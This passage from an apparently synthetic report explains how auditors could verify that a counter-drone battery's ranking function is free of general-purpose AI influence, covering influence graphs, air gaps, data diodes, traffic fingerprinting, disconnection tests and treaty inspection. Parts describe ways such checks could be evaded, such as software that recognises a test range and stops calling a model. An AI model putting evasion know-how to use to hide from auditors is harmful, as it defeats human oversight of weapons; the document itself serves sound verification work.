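The last option is the cheapest. In a larger system, engineers could estimate the cost of cutting each arrow and use standard software to find the cheapest set of cuts.

The army withdraws the assistant's permission to write to the schedule and closes the "assessments" topic. When the reviewers trace backward again, *A(f)* contains the battle-management application, track fusion, classifier, radar, airspace schedule and camera. None is a general-purpose model, so the function is narrow. The battery as a whole is not narrow, because the assistant still uses the language model. The report should also mention that a clerk could create a link by hand by copying a flight time from the assistant's chat window into the schedule.

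### Reporting what nobody could examine

If the manufacturer refuses to let anyone inspect the radar's processor, the reviewers cannot rule out that the radar contains a general-purpose model or receives data from one. The radar feeds the fusion software and therefore belongs to *A(f)*, so the reviewers need a third verdict besides "narrow" and "not narrow".

Let *U* be the set of parts the reviewers could not examine. If a confirmed path leads from a general-purpose model to the function, the function is not narrow, whatever is in *U*. If *A(f)* contains no general-purpose model and no part in *U*, the function is narrow. Otherwise the verdict is "undetermined", and the report should name the parts responsible. For the repaired battery, the reviewers might write that the ranking function is narrow provided that the radar neither contains a general-purpose model nor takes data from one. If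 the manufacturer of the gunner's display had refused instead, the refusal would not have affected the verdict, as long as the reviewers had confirmed that the display sends nothing back.

Under NIST's control CA-3(7), which addresses a similar problem, an organisation should make sure that exchanges with a partner's downstream systems stop when it cannot verify the controls on those systems. A buyer could likewise refuse data from any part it has not examined. That would be reasonable for a chat panel, but few armies would disconnect the radar from a counter-drone battery because they suspected the radar's processor, so they would do better to resolve any doubts about it before buying the radar.

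### What different auditors can conclude

An auditor with the source code and configuration files could find both paths in the battery and confirm that each one changes the ranking. After the repairs, the auditor could certify the function as narrow if the radar's manufacturer cooperates. The certificate would apply only to one configuration on one date. The auditor would also have to check that the installed programs match the source code, for example by rebuilding them and comparing the results, because a digital signature can show who approved a program but not which code went into it.

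A buyer who has only the interface documents would find the path through the schedule, because the documents show every link in that path. That is enough to reject the supplier's claim that the ranking function is narrow. But the buyer would miss the more serious path through the "assessments" topic. If the supplier then fixed the schedule and sent revised documents, the buyer's graph would show no path even though the language model was still reordering the gunner's list. The most favourable finding a buyer can support from documents alone is that the supplier has declared no path. A buyer who wants a stronger finding should make access to the installed configuration a condition of the contract before signing it.

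A foreign inspector has a harder job because the owner may be trying to deceive them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared activities comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared ones. For the battery, the inspector has to confirm that the declared arrows are accurate and then look for arrows and parts the owner left out.

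Most of the technical methods that Baker and colleagues describe would be little help with the battery, because they concern the use of thousands of AI chips for months, whereas the brigade's language model might run on a single server. Their devices for monitoring chips also need much more research. Interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work rely on people, so they don't depend on the size of the computer. The contractor who set up the trial could reveal the "assessments" topic in one sentence. But Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three methods as unclear, and interviews and whistleblowing depend on how loyal people are and how well they lie.

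An inspector with little time should sample parts rather than arrows, because a sample of declared arrows can never include an undeclared one. Opening a part and listing everything that enters it will reveal any undeclared arrows that end there. Suppose a weapon system has 60 parts and three of them have an undeclared input. An inspector who opens 12 parts at random has a 49% chance of finding at least one of the three, and opening 30 raises the chance to 88%. The inspector should always include the part that performs the function. In the battery, opening that part would have revealed the direct path immediately. The other choices should be unpredictable, so that the owner cannot count on hiding the link by moving it further upstream.

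### The objection from secrecy and proprietary code

A defence official might object that none of this can work in practice, because suppliers and governments keep their code and the details of their weapons secret. Fire-control software contains both, and no rival state would hand it to an inspector.

To draw the graph, the reviewers need to know only what enters each part, where its output goes and whether it contains a general-purpose model. They do not need secret details such as the radar's range, the classifier's accuracy or the formula that ranks the tracks. An owner could replace the names of the parts with numbers, and the backward trace would give the same result. The owner's security staff could then show the inspector selected settings instead of the whole system.

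Proprietary code is difficult to review, but it can be contained. NIST acknowledges that software without source code may be hard to review. One of its optional controls allows such software to run only in a confined environment and with explicit approval, and a stricter one prohibits it unless the mission has a compelling need. In a confined environment, engineers can control what enters and leaves a program without reading its code. If the radar's processor can receive data only from its antenna, no outside model can reach it. A model could still be hidden inside the processor, but limited memory would keep it very small, like the models researchers have built for smartwatches.

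Arms control also offers some evidence that states will accept inspections of very sensitive places. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Under non-proliferation treaties, inspectors measure nuclear material and compare a facility's layout with the state's declaration, which is similar to comparing a declared software architecture with the one that was built. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems, although they had faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations.

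The nuclear comparison is less encouraging for undeclared links. An earlier non-proliferation system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. An undeclared message topic is far easier to create than an undeclared reactor, and its owner can delete it before the inspector arrives. Baker's optimism about AI treaties concerns chips in large data centres. He also thinks states are probably less willing to accept the burdens of verification for AI than for nuclear weapons.

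Secrecy rarely prevents reviewers from showing that a function is not narrow, because one confirmed path is enough, even if the rest of the system stays closed. It is a bigger obstacle to certifying that a function is narrow, because reviewers then need to see every part that can influence it. A government can usually get that access from its own suppliers if it insists on it before signing a contract and sends reviewers with the right clearances. An inspector from a rival state usually cannot, and will often have to report that the result is undetermined.

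## What network isolation and air gaps rule out

A supplier may offer the buyer a way to skip the architecture review, using an argument with three steps:

1. The system has no connection to outside networks.
2. General-purpose models run on outside networks.
3. Therefore the system cannot use a general-purpose model.

Network isolation alone does not rule out a link between a military system and a general-purpose AI model. Many systems that suppliers describe as isolated still exchange data with others, and some closed networks now have language models of their own. Even if a system is fully isolated and its network has no model, people can carry a model's output into it. Before 2024, it was a reasonable rule of thumb that an isolated system had no such link. The maker of a counter-drone battery could still make that argument, and an officer who has only used chatbots through a website might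 well accept it.

### What suppliers mean by "isolated"

The word can describe at least five arrangements. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) explains most of them in terms of security domains, which are groups of systems that one organisation runs under a single security policy.

Strictly defined, an air gap means that a system has no network connection to the outside. If the battery had such a gap, the brigade's language model could exchange data with it only when somebody carried a file across. But some people use the term more loosely. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says data can cross an air gap on removable media, such as USB sticks, or through an approved gateway that filters each transfer. A supplier who followed that usage could truthfully call the battery air-gapped even if messages entered it automatically all day. The buyer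 should ask which definition the supplier means.

A separate classified network has no open connection to the internet, but it may connect thousands of computers. This isolation prevents a targeting program from reaching a public chatbot, but not from reaching a model on the same network.

A firewall with an approved list permits connections only between named addresses. A rule that engineers describe as "outbound only" usually lets only the inside computer start a connection, but data can then travel both ways. When the battery's staff assistant sends a prompt, the language model's answer comes back over the same connection, so one outbound rule is enough for a complete direct call. The list also restricts only direct connections. If the battery may contact only the brigade's data server, but that server takes in a model's output, the output can still reach the battery.

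A data diode is a device that lets data travel in only one direction, according to NIST's *Data Diode*. NIST's *unidirectional gateway*, from the same glossary, describes hardware that is physically unable to send anything back and software that copies databases and imitates servers on the far side. A program beyond the diode may therefore seem to be querying the battery's database when it is querying a copy. Reviewers should end the program's arrows at the copy, because nothing the program does there affects the original.

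A cross-domain gateway, which security agencies call a cross-domain solution, connects networks with different levels of trust and passes only data that meets set rules. Under NIST's definition of *cross domain solution*, the transfer can be manual or automatic. The gateway typically checks a message's format, origin and classification marking, and filters out malicious content. These checks do not show whether a language model helped write the message. A correctly formatted entry from the airspace office would pass even if a model had got the time wrong.

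| Arrangement | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap, strictly defined | Live influence in both directions | Files and text that people carry across |
| Separate classified network | Direct traffic with the internet | Traffic between systems on the network |
| Firewall with an approved list | Connections to addresses not on the list | Requests and replies on every approved connection |
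| Diode pointing out of the system | Anything coming in through that device | The system's data, which outside models can read |
| Diode pointing into the system | Anything leaving through that device | Outside data, including models' output |
| Cross-domain gateway | Messages that break its rules | Permitted messages, in one direction or both |

A two-way gateway often contains a pair of diodes pointing in opposite directions, so an auditor who finds one diode in an equipment rack should look for another. Another type of gateway transfers no files but shows one person several networks on a single screen. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that users may type information into the wrong network, or copy and paste it there if the software allows. An officer could also do this on purpose, by reading a language model's answer in one window and entering it in the target list in another.

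A good cross-domain gateway blocks everything that nobody has expressly allowed and records what it passes. Auditors can therefore use its rules as something close to a list of the data flows that cross the boundary, as long as no other connection bypasses the gateway.

### Which way a diode points

Suppose the army removes the battery's staff assistant and installs a data diode that lets data out to brigade headquarters but not in. The battery sends its tracks to headquarters, where a language model reads them and writes an assessment. The model can read every label the classifier produces, but it cannot change a label, retrain the classifier or reorder the gunner's list. Reviewers who trace backward from the ranking function will not reach the model through that connection. If no other path leads from a general-purpose model to the ranking function, the function is narrow. The battery still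 lacks whole-system narrowness, because its data reaches a general-purpose model.

The model's answer can still influence firing decisions through people who act on it. For example, if the assessment is that the small tracks in the north are probably birds, an officer at headquarters might radio the gunner to concentrate on the south. The model's text would then have changed which drone the gunner shoots at, even though nothing passed back through the diode.

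The officer might instead send a technician to raise the confidence threshold at which the fusion software marks a small object as hostile. The radio call affects the function "choose which drone to shoot at", but not "decide the order in which tracks reach the gunner". The technician's change affects both and lasts until somebody reverses it. Reviewers should draw the technician's visit as an arrow with a human check.

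With the diode reversed, the battery receives the airspace schedule from headquarters and sends nothing out. The language model can no longer read the classifier's labels. But if staff at headquarters use the model to prepare the schedule, the model can add a nonexistent friendly flight and push a real drone to the bottom of the gunner's list.

Either diode prevents a direct call from the battery to the model, because the outward diode blocks the reply and the inward diode blocks the request. The outward diode also protects the ranking, but the inward one does not, since it still lets data in.

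An organisation mainly worried about secrecy will often want an inward diode, which lets data into a classified network but not out. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists moving bulk operational data from a sensitive network into a classified one as a typical use for a gateway. An organisation worried about interference with a machine wants data to flow out instead, so a diode that satisfies a security officer may point the wrong way for a weapons tester.

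### The 2025 guidance on physical equipment

The clearest official advice on this question was written for civilian industry. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight partner agencies, including the National Security Agency and its counterparts in Australia, Canada and Britain. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the gates of a dam.

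The guidance arranges systems in levels, from sensors and motors at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Models that predict something specific, such as when a pump will fail, typically run at levels 0 to 3. Large language models typically run on the business networks and may use data exported from the lower levels.

For that export, CISA and its partners prefer "push-based" designs, in which the control network sends an AI system the data it needs without giving it lasting access to the network. Where data must reach business networks, they recommend one-way transfers and audited staging buffers, which are intermediate stores where staff can check the data. They also advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for this equipment.

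A weapons programme could copy the rule on the direction of data flow almost unchanged. The battery would send its tracks to a data store at headquarters, the language model would read the store, and no software would send anything back to the battery.

But the rule would not guarantee that the ranking function was narrow. The agencies want to stop attackers from getting in through the AI system, so they object to persistent inbound access, not to every inbound message. A file of recommended settings that somebody loads once a day might satisfy them and would still be an influence path. They also expect some advice to return through people, and suggest that when an AI system only makes recommendations, engineers put them through the site's existing procedure for approving changes. This human check is sensible and belongs on the reviewers' graph.

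Some of the advice on suppliers would help with the battery's radar, whose processor the manufacturer would not let anyone examine. CISA warns that some equipment now comes with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. It tells operators to ask for explicit details of the AI features, including where any models run and whether the product works without constant access to the supplier's cloud. It also says operators should be able to turn AI features off. A written answer from the radar's manufacturer would give the buyer a specific claim to test, and perhaps a remedy if the claim were false, but it would not prove that the radar is narrow.

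The guidance also recommends that operators list the AI components and every component that relies on them, and that they distinguish AI systems from ordinary programs and users in their logs. Both measures would greatly help an auditor. But the guidance is voluntary, and the agencies wrote it for critical infrastructure, so a defence supplier can ignore it without breaking any rule.

### Frontier models inside classified networks

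General-purpose models have run inside closed government networks since at least May 2024. DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) reported that Microsoft had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in an isolated cloud for top-secret work. A senior Microsoft executive said it was the first time a major language model had operated fully separated from the internet (Fortune, 2024). The Pentagon had not yet accredited the system, so analysts may not have been using it that month.

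According to Defense One (2024), the model had no physical connection to the public internet, but people on the Defense Department's classified network would be able to use it. An air gap around a whole network blocks connections to the internet but not connections between systems inside the network.

Defense One also reported that users would be unable to train the model on new information. This should ease worries that the model might absorb one user's secrets and repeat them to another, but it does not limit what the model's answers can affect. GPT-4 could summarise a report wrongly in an isolated data centre just as easily as on the internet.

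More models followed, including Claude, which reached classified networks through Palantir's software and was used in Maven there. CSIS calls Anthropic the first frontier AI company to deploy its models in those environments. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's announcement six months before Palantir's, though CSIS may be counting only companies that deploy models they built themselves. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks.

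There is also evidence that Maven users have tried general-purpose models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had complained of relying on one vendor, comparing users' reactions to ChatGPT and to xAI's Grok. Michael was promoting the department's switch of suppliers, so his report that users liked the new models better deserves some caution, but there is less reason to doubt that they had access to the models.

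A particular classified network may still contain no general-purpose model, and a supplier may know this for certain, but a buyer cannot infer it from the classification. The buyer needs a list of the network's services and the models they use.

### Models that run on one machine

A system with no network can still contain a general-purpose model, because some developers publish open-weight models. Anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, and run the model without contacting the developer again. An engineer could copy one of these models onto the battery's computer at the factory, and it would still run after an air gap was installed.

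The main practical limit is memory. An auditor can estimate the memory that a model's parameters need from their number and from how many bits the computer uses to store each one:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The Llama model that ran on the user's device in the Minions experiment has 8 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, it needs 8 × 16 ÷ 8 = 16 GB, where dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. Engineers can round the parameters to 4 bits each, usually with a small loss of quality. The model then needs 8 × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

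OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, has about 117 billion parameters and stores most of them at roughly 4 bits each. Its weights take up about 117 × 4 ÷ 8 = 58.5 GB. They fit on one data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, in a server that a vehicle could carry.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of the smartwatch models | 30 million | 0.06 GB | 0.015 GB |
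| Llama 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 234 GB | 58.5 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 335.5 GB |

These are not the newest models, but the calculation works for any model whose developer publishes its parameter count. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's, so an outsider cannot do the calculation for the model in Microsoft's top-secret cloud. The calculation also gives only a minimum, because a language model needs extra memory for the text it is working on.

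An auditor can rearrange the formula to find the largest model that a computer could hold. If the classifier's computer has 8 GB of memory and the classifier and operating system use 6 GB, the remaining 2 GB could hold at most 2 × 8 ÷ 4 = 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each. That excludes the 8-billion-parameter Llama at this precision but leaves room for either of the 3-billion-parameter models from the same experiment. The auditor should also calculate the limit at 2 bits, which is 8 billion parameters, because engineers have made models work at that precision, though with a greater loss of quality.

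Too little memory does not by itself rule out a model, because a computer can keep the model on its disk and load it in pieces. This is very slow, so it would be no use for ranking drones that arrive in twenty seconds, but it might be good enough for a maintenance note that nobody reads until morning. Storage is a firmer limit because the whole model has to be stored somewhere. A computer with only 1 GB of total storage cannot hold a 3-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, because the parameters alone take 1.5 GB. The auditor also has to add up the capacity of every computer inside the air gap, since engineers can divide a large model among several.

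Hardware limits are most useful for small, sealed parts such as the radar's processor. Even if the manufacturer reveals only how much memory and storage the part has, an auditor might still be able to exclude every model above a certain size. Models as small as those built for smartwatches would remain possible, though whether they count as general-purpose is debatable.

A limit on a computer's memory can't rule out its use of a model on another machine. A thousand-word prompt takes up about 6 kilobytes, and a program that sends it to the brigade's server needs hardly more. A large memory doesn't prove that a computer contains a model either, because 80 GB might be storing hours of video from the battery's camera.

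### What people carry across the gap

Suppose the battery has a true air gap and no general-purpose model on any of its computers. A clerk at headquarters uses a chatbot on an office computer to turn forty emails into the next day's airspace schedule, saves the schedule to a USB stick and sends it to the battery by truck. The chatbot gets one flight time wrong. That error causes the battery's fusion software to mark a hostile drone as friendly the next evening, even though the chatbot's model and the battery have never exchanged a message.

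An air gap can also fail through mistakes or attacks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that routine maintenance and removable media can compromise one, and that administrators sometimes misconfigure the equipment that separates networks.

Even so, an air gap greatly reduces a model's influence. The chatbot at headquarters wrote its schedule a day in advance, without information on where the drone would be. It could not track the approach of track 17 and respond within a second, as the brigade's language model could over a live link. If every file enters through one desk and a clerk logs it, an auditor can read the log and ask who or what wrote each file. With a live connection, the auditor might have to review thousands of messages an hour.

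The supplier can repair its argument by showing that no general-purpose model runs on any computer inside the gap, and that nothing the function reads from outside contains such a model's output. Software that engineers wrote with a model's help before the final acceptance test would not count against the supplier. Both claims need evidence, so the buyer still needs an architecture review, which could be fairly short for a battery with ten parts and one USB port.

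### Why a shared network is not a link

Sharing a classified network with a language model does not by itself link a system to that model, so an auditor would be wrong to fail every system on such a network. A supply program and a language model can share a network for years without exchanging data if the program has no credential for the model, reads nothing the model writes, and sends nothing to a place the model reads from. If the program could reach the model, the supplier could no longer claim that the whole system is narrow, but its other claims would be unaffected.

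It can be hard to settle this from public statements, as with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. Kelly (2026), a Google vice president, says Google's Gemini was the first model on it, in December 2025. An unnamed US official with access told Vincent in September 2026, "There's no API access to GenAI.mil. I can't build agents." The official also could not use it inside an email inbox. If this is right, an auditor could rule out direct calls to the platform's models from software elsewhere on the network.

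The remark about agents is hard to reconcile with other evidence. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* announced that all 3 million of its personnel could build their own AI assistants on GenAI.mil without writing code. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reported that users had built more than 103,000 agents by mid-April, less than five weeks after the tool appeared, and were running about 180,000 sessions a week. The article that quotes the official also includes a photograph, dated 23 July, of a GenAI.mil team teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents.

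The official was probably wrong about the platform as a whole, or meant something more demanding by "agents". The official was comparing it with Claude, which they paid for at home and found far more productive. An agent that drafts a report inside GenAI.mil is much more limited than one that can work through an inbox.

The claim about API access may still be correct. Agent Designer lets people build agents inside the platform, whereas an API would let programs outside it send requests. The number of agents is therefore very weak evidence of whether outside software can call the models. That number is also unclear. Users had built 103,000 agents by April, but Cameron Stanley's figure for May was more than 60,000 deployed agents, perhaps because many of those built never went into use.

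There is some evidence of calls in the other direction, from AI agents to military data. Olness (2026), an official in the Defense Standardization Program, states in the slides *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research* that users can connect agents directly to the War Data Platform, the department's central store of data on areas such as logistics and maintenance. While reading a contractor's proposal, an agent could then look up how often a part has failed, even if outside software had no API access to the platform.

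The slides are weak evidence. The last one reproduces a prompt asking an AI to help create the briefing, and the slides were still awaiting clearance for public release. They also mix present features with "visionary" ones, so an auditor should confirm the connection with the people who run the data platform.

If the connection works as Olness describes, a model can read the output of an application that only supplies data to the War Data Platform but cannot change what the application does, as with the battery behind its outward diode. People can still act on what the model produces. According to Breaking Defense, some of the most popular agents draft staff estimates, which set out what an operation will require. A person should review each draft, but if a planner accepts a wrong fuel figure, the model has influenced the operation without any API.

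If an agent could write to the data platform as well as read it, every application that used the records it wrote would depend on a general-purpose model's output, even if the application's owners were unaware of GenAI.mil. The slides describe only queries, so an auditor should ask the platform's administrators for the write permissions of every account that an agent can use.

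## Checking the fielded system and keeping the finding current

After the repairs, reviewers would find the counter-drone battery narrow for ranking tracks, provided its radar has no link to a general-purpose model. But their evidence would come from the documents, code and settings of one battery. Suppose the army builds forty, and on the twenty-third a repair crew leaves a mobile-phone modem plugged into the battle-management computer. A fault-diagnosis program uses the modem to send error reports to a commercial language model and installs whatever settings the model returns. Comparing the first battery with its diagrams would not reveal the modem.

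Settings can be misleading even for the battery that the reviewers examined, because a program may have a model's address written into its code or download new settings each time it starts. Someone therefore has to check what the fielded battery does. They can record its network traffic, look for traffic that resembles a language model's, inspect its computers, or cut off the model and see what changes.

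### Recording traffic at the boundary

A network tap copies everything passing along a cable. If an auditor fits one to each cable that crosses the system boundary, the recording will show the address, time and size of every message, even when encryption hides the content. The auditor can then match each flow to an arrow on the reviewers' graph and ask for an explanation of any connection to an undocumented address.

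The staff assistant still uses the brigade's language model, so some traffic to that model is normal. The recording shows that the battery contacted the model's server, but it may not show which program did so if all the programs share one outgoing address. Boundary recording is therefore a better test of whether the whole system is narrow than of whether a particular function is.

A tap on the cables would miss the modem on the twenty-third battery, so the auditor also has to search for radio signals. The tap would have missed the "assessments" topic too, because those messages never left the battery. The recording should cover a full maintenance cycle, including at least one software update, because a recording made on Tuesday will not capture a job that runs on Sunday night.

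### Recognising a language model in encrypted traffic

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each message, which is the size of the original text plus a small constant. An observer who cannot read the text can still see a long series of small messages with short gaps between them. A weather lookup would more likely appear as one request and one reply.

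In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much these patterns reveal. They sent questions to 28 commercial models and recorded the encrypted replies. They used 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, asking each one 100 times, and 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering conversations from the size and timing of the messages, and tested the classifiers on phrasings left out of the training.

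The researchers scored the classifier on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) with recall (the share of conversations about the topic that it flags). A perfect classifier scores 100%. The score was above 98% for 17 of the 28 models. It was lower for Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%), possibly because those services bundle several tokens into each message. McDonald and Bar Or also projected the results to a network with 10,000 other conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, the classifier would still find 5% to 20% of the money laundering conversations without a false alarm.

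An auditor cannot use these figures to estimate how accurately a classifier would detect a language model. All the traffic in each test came from conversations with the same language model, so the classifier learned to distinguish one topic from others, not a language model from a radar feed or a map download. The related attacks that McDonald and Bar Or describe also start from a known model. In one, Weiss and colleagues reconstructed plausible sentences from token lengths. In another, Zhang and colleagues used total response time to estimate how many tokens a model had produced, which can reveal the language of a translation.

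Distinguishing a streamed chat from a radar feed may well be easier than distinguishing two chats. But military software has less reason than a chat window to stream a reply. A program that needs a threat score from 1 to 10 can wait for the whole answer, which then arrives as one small message, much like one from the weather service. Services can also make their traffic harder to recognise by adding random padding, bundling tokens or inserting extra messages. Some providers have already introduced countermeasures in response to McDonald and Bar Or's study, though none of the three defences they tested stopped the attack completely.

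False alarms would be less of a problem for an auditor than for a spy. Suppose the battery opens 100,000 connections a day, ten of them to a language model, and a detector catches 90% of those ten but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The detector would flag nine real connections to the model and about 100 false ones. A spy who acted on these flags would usually be wrong, but an auditor can ask the battery's engineers to explain each one.

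Low recall also matters less if the battery calls a model often. A detector that caught only 10% of model conversations would have a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of fifty, as long as its misses were independent. But if the replies were unstreamed and the detector could not recognise unstreamed replies, it would miss all fifty. The auditor can use a detection as a lead but should give very little weight to the absence of one.

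### Inspecting the computers

An administrator can list the programs running on a computer and each program's open connections. On the twenty-third battery, that list would show the fault-diagnosis program using the modem. It would also identify the program that had contacted the brigade's server, which the boundary recording could not do.

Many computers run AI models on an accelerator, a chip that often has its own memory. Standard tools show how much of that memory each program uses. An image classifier may need a few hundred megabytes, far less than most language models. If a program called "track filter" uses 5 GB, it is worth checking whether it contains a language model.

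Stored files can reveal a model that is not running. The auditor can compare each large file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the hashes of published open-weight models. Retraining a model changes its hash, and encryption hides what a file is, but the file will still take up several gigabytes, and the auditor can ask for an explanation of it.

This inspection covers only one moment, so it can miss a model that loads only during a large raid. A tampered operating system can also leave programs off the list, so the auditor can copy the storage and examine the copy on a trusted machine. Very small models may still go unnoticed among ordinary files, and a search of the battery's disks won't find a model on the brigade's server.

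Inspectors can sometimes examine a weapon without its owner's help. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* summarises a New York Times investigation into a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators examined the wreckage and identified an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer and software that appeared to choose the target by visual recognition. Nvidia sells that computer with 4 to 64 GB of memory, enough for a small language model, so investigators could not conclude from the hardware alone that the drone's AI was narrow. The software was better evidence, but they could get it only after the attack.

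### Cutting off the model

In a disconnection test, the auditor runs a set of missions twice, once with the model available and once without it. For the battery, each mission could be a recording of camera and radar data, so the ranking software receives identical input both times. If the gunner's list changes, the model probably influenced it.

Some systems produce slightly different lists when nothing has changed, so the auditor should run each mission twice with the model connected to see how much variation is normal. The auditor should switch off the model service before cutting the whole network, because cutting the network might also remove the airspace schedule.

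An unchanged list is harder to interpret. The software may have reused the model's saved answers, or it may have switched to a backup model on the battery's own computer. The auditor would notice the switch only by inspecting that computer during the test. The schedule may also still contain flight times that a model wrote last week. Before the second run, the auditor should clear saved answers and replace any stored data that a model wrote.

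The model's replies may also happen to match the software's default. Suppose the ranking software treats a missing threat level as "medium", and the model answers "medium" in every test mission. Removing the model would not change the rankings in those missions, although a reply of "low" could still hide a real drone. A more sensitive test keeps the connection but replaces the model's replies with deliberately wrong ones. The army should run this test on a training range, away from any battery that is guarding people.

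### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the auditor also monitors 300 connected runs and finds none in which the ranking software, or anything that feeds it, calls a language model. This result puts an upper limit on how often such calls are likely to happen, but it does not prove that they never do.

Let *p* be the probability of a call in any one run. If the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no calls in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

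(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 runs, *p* is 0.99%, or 1% by the common statistical shortcut 3/*n*. So if the software called a model in at least 1% of runs, the test would have had at least a 95% chance of catching it.

| Runs with no calls | 95% upper bound per run | Time at ten minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 5 hours |
| 300 | 0.99% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 3 weeks |
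| 30,000 | 0.01% | 7 months |

A bound of 1% may not reassure a buyer. If forty batteries each handle 250 missions a year, a 1% rate would mean about 100 missions each year with a call to a model.

The runs also have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same mission may not be. If the auditor plays ten recorded missions thirty times each, software that always responds to a recording in the same way will give thirty copies of each result. The auditor then has only ten independent runs, and the upper bound is 26%. Lowering it to 1% would take 300 different missions.

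More seriously, the bound applies only to missions like those in the test. Suppose the software calls a language model whenever more than twenty drones arrive together in a mass raid, and no test mission has more than six. The auditor would find no calls however many times the test was run, even though the software makes one in every mass raid. If 15 of the 300 missions had been mass raids, all without a call, the upper bound for mass raids alone would still be 18%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 mass raids without a call.

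The code is the best guide to which conditions to test. An auditor who can read it can look for the conditions that lead to a call to the model, such as "more than twenty tracks" or "confidence below 40%", and write a test mission for each. Without the code, the auditor has to guess, and can ask engineers and gunners to suggest unusual situations.

A dishonest owner could write software that recognises a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this for years, reducing their emissions only when the software detected laboratory conditions. Similarly, a battery could stop calling a model whenever its position matched the test range. The statistics don't protect against this, because the owner has made the missions that matter differ from those in the test.

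### Network monitoring under a treaty

In an early working paper on verifying AI agreements, which has not been formally peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues propose installing network taps inside a data centre to copy the data that AI chips exchange. Both sides would vet the taps beforehand. A small, physically secured group of computers would then check the copied data against the work the owner had declared, without revealing the owner's secrets to the inspectors. Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest would need new hardware around each chip. Nobody has yet solved the central problem of showing from the captured data that the chips ran only the declared work.

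The proposal would not transfer well to a weapon. A language model that fits on one chip, as gpt-oss-120b does, may produce no traffic between chips for a tap to copy. Unlike a data centre, the battery moves and may go to war. Few armies would let a rival attach a recording device to an air-defence system that the rival might attack.

Taps could still help at the other end of the link. If a military ran its language models in a large monitored data centre, taps there might eventually confirm which models it was running, but they would not show which weapons used the answers.

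Inspectors could verify more with a supervised disconnection test. They would choose one of the forty batteries at random, watch the owner's engineers run the missions in a radio-shielded building, and learn only whether the two ranked lists matched. The software could still detect that it was being tested, or the owner could refuse to take part. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a lack of cooperation as a violation of procedure in itself.

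### Updates, plugins and changed settings

A correct audit finding can become outdated without anyone acting dishonestly. For example, three months after the audit, the supplier might update the track-fusion software so that it reads a remarks field the old version ignored. A unit might give the battle-management application a plugin that answers officers' questions about the tracks but can also edit them. An administrator might change one setting in a coordinating layer, causing a function that used to apply a fixed formula to call a language model instead. Any of these changes could create an influence path even though the existing components keep the same names.

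A signed configuration makes such changes visible. At the end of the audit, the reviewers list every program, plugin, prompt template, permission and model setting that their finding depends on, compute a hash for each one, and digitally sign the list. Anyone can later recompute the hashes and find out within minutes whether a listed item has changed. The check cannot show whether a change matters, and it misses anything that the reviewers left off the list. A company that runs a model could also replace it under the same name, and the battery's own settings would still match.

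The Pentagon now requires part of this record. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. It requires software teams to record the models and versions they use to generate or test code, in a package similar to a software parts list. An auditor could learn from this that a language model wrote the ranking software. But as MeriTalk quotes it, the rule does not cover models that the finished software calls while it runs, which matter more for a finding about links. One more sentence in the instruction would be enough to include them.

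Someone with control of the computer could fake the result of a hash check. Hardware attestation makes that harder. A security chip measures each piece of software as the computer starts and signs the measurements with a key that never leaves the chip. A remote auditor can then compare the signed report with the approved list. Secure boot, a related feature, stops the computer from starting software that lacks an approved signature.

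Attestation suits a government that audits its own suppliers. Baker and colleagues note that some security features of this kind are already common in AI chips, but warn of severe problems when the inspector cannot trust the chip's maker. An inspector from a rival state would have to consider that the owner might have built a chip that signs false reports. Start-up measurements also miss any plugin that loads later, unless the system is set to measure that as well.

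### What should trigger a new audit

The reviewers' graph can reduce the number of repeat audits. The set *A(f)* contains the parts that can influence the function, so a change matters if it alters one of those parts or lets something new send data to one.

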